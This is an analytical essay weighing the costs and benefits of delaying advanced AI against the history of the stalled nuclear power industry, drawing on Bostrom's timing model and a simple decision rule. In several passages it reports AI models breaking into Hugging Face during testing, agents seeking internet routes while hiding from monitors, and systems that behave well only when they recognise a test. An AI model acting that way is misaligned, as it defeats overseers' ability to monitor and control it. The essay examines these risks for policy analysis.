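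In some ways AI is easier to test than a reactor. Developers can copy a model and put it in the same situation thousands of times, while engineers can't deliberately melt down a full-size plant to study the result. Developers can also examine a model's internal activity. OpenAI's monitoring begins with detectors that read this activity and don't depend on the model's own account of its reasons. Nobody has shown that such detectors would catch a capable system that was trying to avoid them, but they could make a delay worthwhile.

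### What people use in the meantime

If a company withholds an AI system, people go on dying from the diseases and poverty that kill them now. A death from cancer is as bad as a death from coal smoke, so opponents of delay are right to count these deaths, but they lack evidence that the system would have prevented them. A terawatt-hour of nuclear power replaces most of a terawatt-hour from coal or gas, and there is no comparable figure for AI. Even Bostrom expects that AI just short of superintelligence would cut death rates slowly, because new medicines have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world.

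People can also still use the AI that companies have already released. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers still had GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the difference between the two. The loss from not building a reactor was rarely that small, at least until wind and solar power became cheap.

A company can also use an AI system that it withholds from the public, whereas an unbuilt reactor generates nothing. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used a research version of Anthropic's model Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Maintainers of proof-checking software say they have verified the proof, according to Exame. But internal use still carries some of the danger. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, long before any release, and Anthropic says that keeping a system in-house doesn't remove its risks.

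One possible equivalent of coal smoke is harm from older AI systems that a better one would have prevented. For example, older systems could help criminals attack computers that the new one could have defended. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. If that is right, withholding a trustworthy model would leave people exposed to attacks, but so far nobody has measured the effect.

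### How long a delay lasts

American utilities ordered no reactors for about 30 years, so workers and suppliers had to relearn how to build them when construction began at Vogtle. OpenAI's training pauses lasted 11 days and two weeks, too short a time for anyone to forget how to train a model.

Even a long pause in AI would probably not make the technology harder to build, whereas a long nuclear pause risks leaving nobody able to build reactors. Chips and training methods would keep improving, so developers could make a much larger jump after the pause than if they had continued steadily. Bostrom lists this jump among the ways a pause could backfire, partly because people would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems.

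The nuclear case is a better guide to how short delays turn into long ones. San Onofre's owners closed the plant permanently after waiting eight months for permission to restart one reactor. Bostrom describes how a pause on AI could lengthen in the same way. He compares it to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another moment. Even if nobody changes their mind, the people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades.

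He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless one company or an international body controlled the decision. Nuclear history partly supports him, since some countries kept building reactors when others stopped.

### Rivals who go on building

When France built reactors and the United States didn't, Americans missed out on the benefits, but the French plants did them no harm. An American company that withholds a dangerous AI system prevents much less harm if a rival releases an equally dangerous one a few months later. *Open-weight* models, whose files anyone can download and run, trail the best closed American models by just over four months, according to a September estimate from Mozilla reported by Tom's Hardware. If a company waits a year, another developer's system may therefore cause the same disaster.

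Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, compare AI with nuclear weapons rather than power stations, and find AI much harder to contain. Companies produced 51 notable models in 2023, while governments produced two. Developers can also copy a finished model at almost no cost, whereas other countries can usually spot a shipment of reactors or centrifuges. But they see one useful similarity in that both technologies need scarce physical inputs. The United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power for advanced AI, so an agreement between them could slow most of the field.

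Bostrom writes that a leading developer could, without any agreement, use up its lead on safety work and release its system just before a competitor caught up. This delay is less likely than a government ban to become permanent, because it ends by itself. But it leaves little time for safety work when the lead is only a few months. If two projects are level, he suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

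Commercial interest can distort the argument in both industries. After Chernobyl, fossil fuel companies spent more on American election campaigns while reactors were unpopular. In AI, the companies that warn most about danger might profit from strict rules that hold back cheaper competitors. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the safety concerns are sincere but that the commercial motive is large.

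### Who notices the loss

The comparison is strongest here because nobody can identify either the patients a withheld AI would have saved or the people killed by coal smoke.

When an AI model is delayed, its developer notices straight away. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same business customers, and each loses sales whenever it holds a model back. An American utility could make about as much money from a coal plant as from a reactor, so it had little reason to fight for the reactor. AI companies therefore face much stronger pressure against excess caution than the nuclear industry did in the 1970s. But that pressure comes from what customers pay for, which in November included better slides and spreadsheets. Very sick people who might benefit from an AI's medical research in ten years aren't customers, and the harm to them is as hard to see as the deaths from unbuilt reactors.

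### A rule for how long to wait

A simple calculation puts both sides in the same units. Delay pays if

Δp × L > D × B

where Δp is the fall in the chance of catastrophe that the delay buys, L is the number of lives at stake, D is the length of the delay in years and B is the number of lives an aligned AI would save each year. The left side is the number of lives the delay saves on average, and the right side is the number it costs.

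Suppose a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people (L) and a year's delay would lead to 6 million deaths (B). The figure for B is about a tenth of the 62 million people who die each year, based on Bostrom's estimate of 170,000 deaths a day. To be justified, the delay has to cut the chance of catastrophe by at least 6 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.075 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 1% would have to believe that a year's work could remove at least 7.5% of it.

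The table shows how large a cut, in percentage points, delays of different lengths would need. It starts with the 11-day pause in September and the seven weeks between the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and the release of its successor, and ends with a delay as long as the American gap in reactor orders.

| Delay | AI would save 600,000 lives a year | 6 million | 62 million (all deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
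| 11 days | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 7 weeks | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1 year | 0.0075 | 0.075 | 0.78 |
| 10 years | 0.075 | 0.75 | 7.8 |
| 30 years | 0.23 | 2.3 | 23 |

For a reactor, the same rule gives a very different answer. A 1-gigawatt plant that replaces European coal power saves about 226 lives a year. If a major accident kills 60,000 people, TORCH's upper figure for Chernobyl, a year's delay would have to cut the chance of one by 0.38 percentage points to be worth it. At the historical rate of one in 20,000 reactor-years, a plant that runs for 40 years has a 0.2% chance of one. So even a year's delay that made the reactor perfectly safe would have led to more deaths than it prevented. If the plant replaced gas, a year's delay that removed about a fifth of the risk would have been worth it.

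The number of lives at stake makes delay much easier to justify for AI than for nuclear power, but only if the chance of catastrophe is large enough. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.01% can't expect any delay to cut it by 0.075 percentage points, so for them the rule gives much the same answer for AI as for a reactor that would replace coal. People who cite the nuclear stall as a warning against slowing AI and people who reject the comparison often disagree mainly about the chance of catastrophe.

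### Whether waiting makes AI safer

Δp is the weakest part of the rule, because delay may not reduce the risk. If a rival releases a dangerous system anyway, Δp is close to zero. Delay could even raise the risk, which would make Δp negative. Bostrom lists many ways for a pause to go wrong, such as a ban that drives work into secret military programmes, or one that comes so early that people dismiss the next warning. Suppose a year's delay has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 0.2 points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cut is only 0.04 points, which is too small to justify the year in the example above.

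Better safety methods might help less than they should. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that it can easily be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. If such actors get better safety methods, they may release their systems earlier.

Bostrom's own model replaces the fixed Δp with a risk that falls by a constant proportion each year. He assumes that without AI everyone has the same yearly chance of death, 1 in 40, and that after a successful launch it falls to 1 in 1,400. Under those assumptions, a developer should wait until the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

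(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the work halves the risk every year, r is 0.69 and the developer should launch once the risk is down to 3.4%. If it removes only 10% a year, the developer should launch at 18.6%, because further waiting gains so little. The table shows the delays that follow from the formula.

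| Risk at the start | Safety work cuts it by 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 5% | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

These delays are too short, even for someone who accepts the rest of the model. Bostrom assumes a yearly death rate of 1 in 40 because the average person has 40 years left to live. Among 8 billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the 62 million that his daily figure implies. Most of those deaths will come late, when people are old, so the present death rate is more accurate for a delay of a few years. If the risk halves every year, using the present rate raises the best delay from 2.6 years to 4.3 for a starting risk of 20%, and from 7 months to 2.3 years for a starting risk of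 5%.

Bostrom also expects safety work to go much faster once the finished system exists, because researchers can then study it and use it to help them. He suggests a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, and slower gains after that. In most of his scenarios, the best pause then lasts between a few months and a few years. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move fast towards the capability and then slow down before full use.

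The events of 2026 partly support this. OpenAI learned what its strongest models could break out of only by having them try. The nuclear lesson also needs changing here. It would have been better to settle reactor safety requirements before construction began, but much of the evidence that AI safety requirements depend on doesn't exist until the system is built.

Bostrom then adds safety tests to the model. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so one with an 80% chance of causing disaster fails four times out of five. The tests can distinguish terrible systems from tolerable ones, but not a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Testing improves the average outcome because developers can release a system early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. But the model doesn't include dangerous systems that recognise a test and behave well during it. If such a system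 kept passing, developers would release it early when they most needed to wait.

### How many lives, and whose

Nobody knows B, the number of lives an aligned AI would save each year. It could be near zero for a system that mainly writes documents, and no realistic figure stays above 62 million for long. If a year's delay pushes back every later discovery by a year, the loss is a year of benefits at whatever level they eventually reach, rather than the benefits of the system's first year.

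Bostrom's most striking result depends on assuming that superintelligence would greatly extend life. He compares launching it now with never launching it, and finds that launching raises the average person's life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%. This is because success would give people 1,400 more years instead of 40, and 3% of 1,400 is about 40. If AI added only 20 years to the 40, the threshold would fall to 33%. He notes that few people would stake their lives on a coin flip to double the years they have left, and a later version of the model that accounts for this dislike of risk favours longer waits.

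A LessWrong reader discussing *Optimal timing for superintelligence* expected people to quote its calculation as a case for speed, although it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the paper's viewpoint as the whole truth and wanted to see what one part of a fuller view would imply. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. The paper doesn't go that far. Bostrom denies that it supports any policy on its own and recommends being ready to slow down at the end, though these caveats are harder to remember than the 97% figure.

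Both the simple rule and the 2026 paper count only people alive today. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) shows how much that matters. Bostrom estimated that every second's delay in settling our part of the universe forgoes more than ten trillion possible human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so arriving late loses very little compared with never arriving. He concluded that, for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

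On that view, a year's delay is justified if it cuts the risk by only a ten-millionth of a percentage point, 750,000 times less than in the example with 6 million lives. If the delay raised the risk by the same amount, the reasoning would count just as strongly against it. On this view, then, whether delay lowers or raises the risk (the sign of Δp) matters far more than the estimate of B. Bostrom also said in 2003 that someone who cares mainly about existing people would have to balance speed against safety, and the 2026 paper works out that balance.

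Most people probably give future generations some weight without fully accepting that conclusion, which would justify waiting thousands of years for a trivial gain in safety. Even a modest weight means that a delay doesn't have to reduce risk as much to be justified. The accounts of nuclear deaths can mostly leave future generations out, because a reactor accident doesn't determine whether those generations will exist. The exceptions are the effects of carbon dioxide and the small chance that more reactors would lead to nuclear war.

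### Counting the cost and setting an end

Two practices from the nuclear case still make sense for AI. Whoever delays a system should estimate what is lost because of the delay and say beforehand what evidence would end the delay.

American nuclear regulators never had to ask what a utility would burn if a reactor became too expensive. An AI developer or regulator could publish an estimate of the losses from withholding a system, including what people would use instead. The estimate for the 11-day pause would have been short, because the pause mainly hurt OpenAI. It would be much longer if a company proposed to keep a system inside its laboratory for five years after the system had shown it could find effective drugs. That estimate might lead the company to let hospitals and universities use the system under supervision, which would recover part of the benefit and produce evidence about the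 system's behaviour.

OpenAI has explained why it stopped more clearly than it has explained when it would be satisfied. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI intends to keep frontier training off the internet until it feels its safeguards are adequate, but it gives no test for that. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) does require a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. After the September pause, the company reported that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. That would have been a reasonable condition for restarting if OpenAI had published it when it stopped, along with who would check the result.

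Such conditions are better if they don't rely on the system's good behaviour, since a system that recognises tests might meet them without being safe. It is easier to check whether agents can escape a sandbox than whether they would want to. Bostrom doubts that a government could write precise enough criteria for releasing a superintelligence, and he may be right. New evidence will sometimes justify changing the conditions, as it should have when the agents found previously unknown flaws. But a regulator can still set a date for a decision, name the people who will make it, and say what happens if they miss the date, unlike at San Onofre, where nobody had to answer by any particular day.
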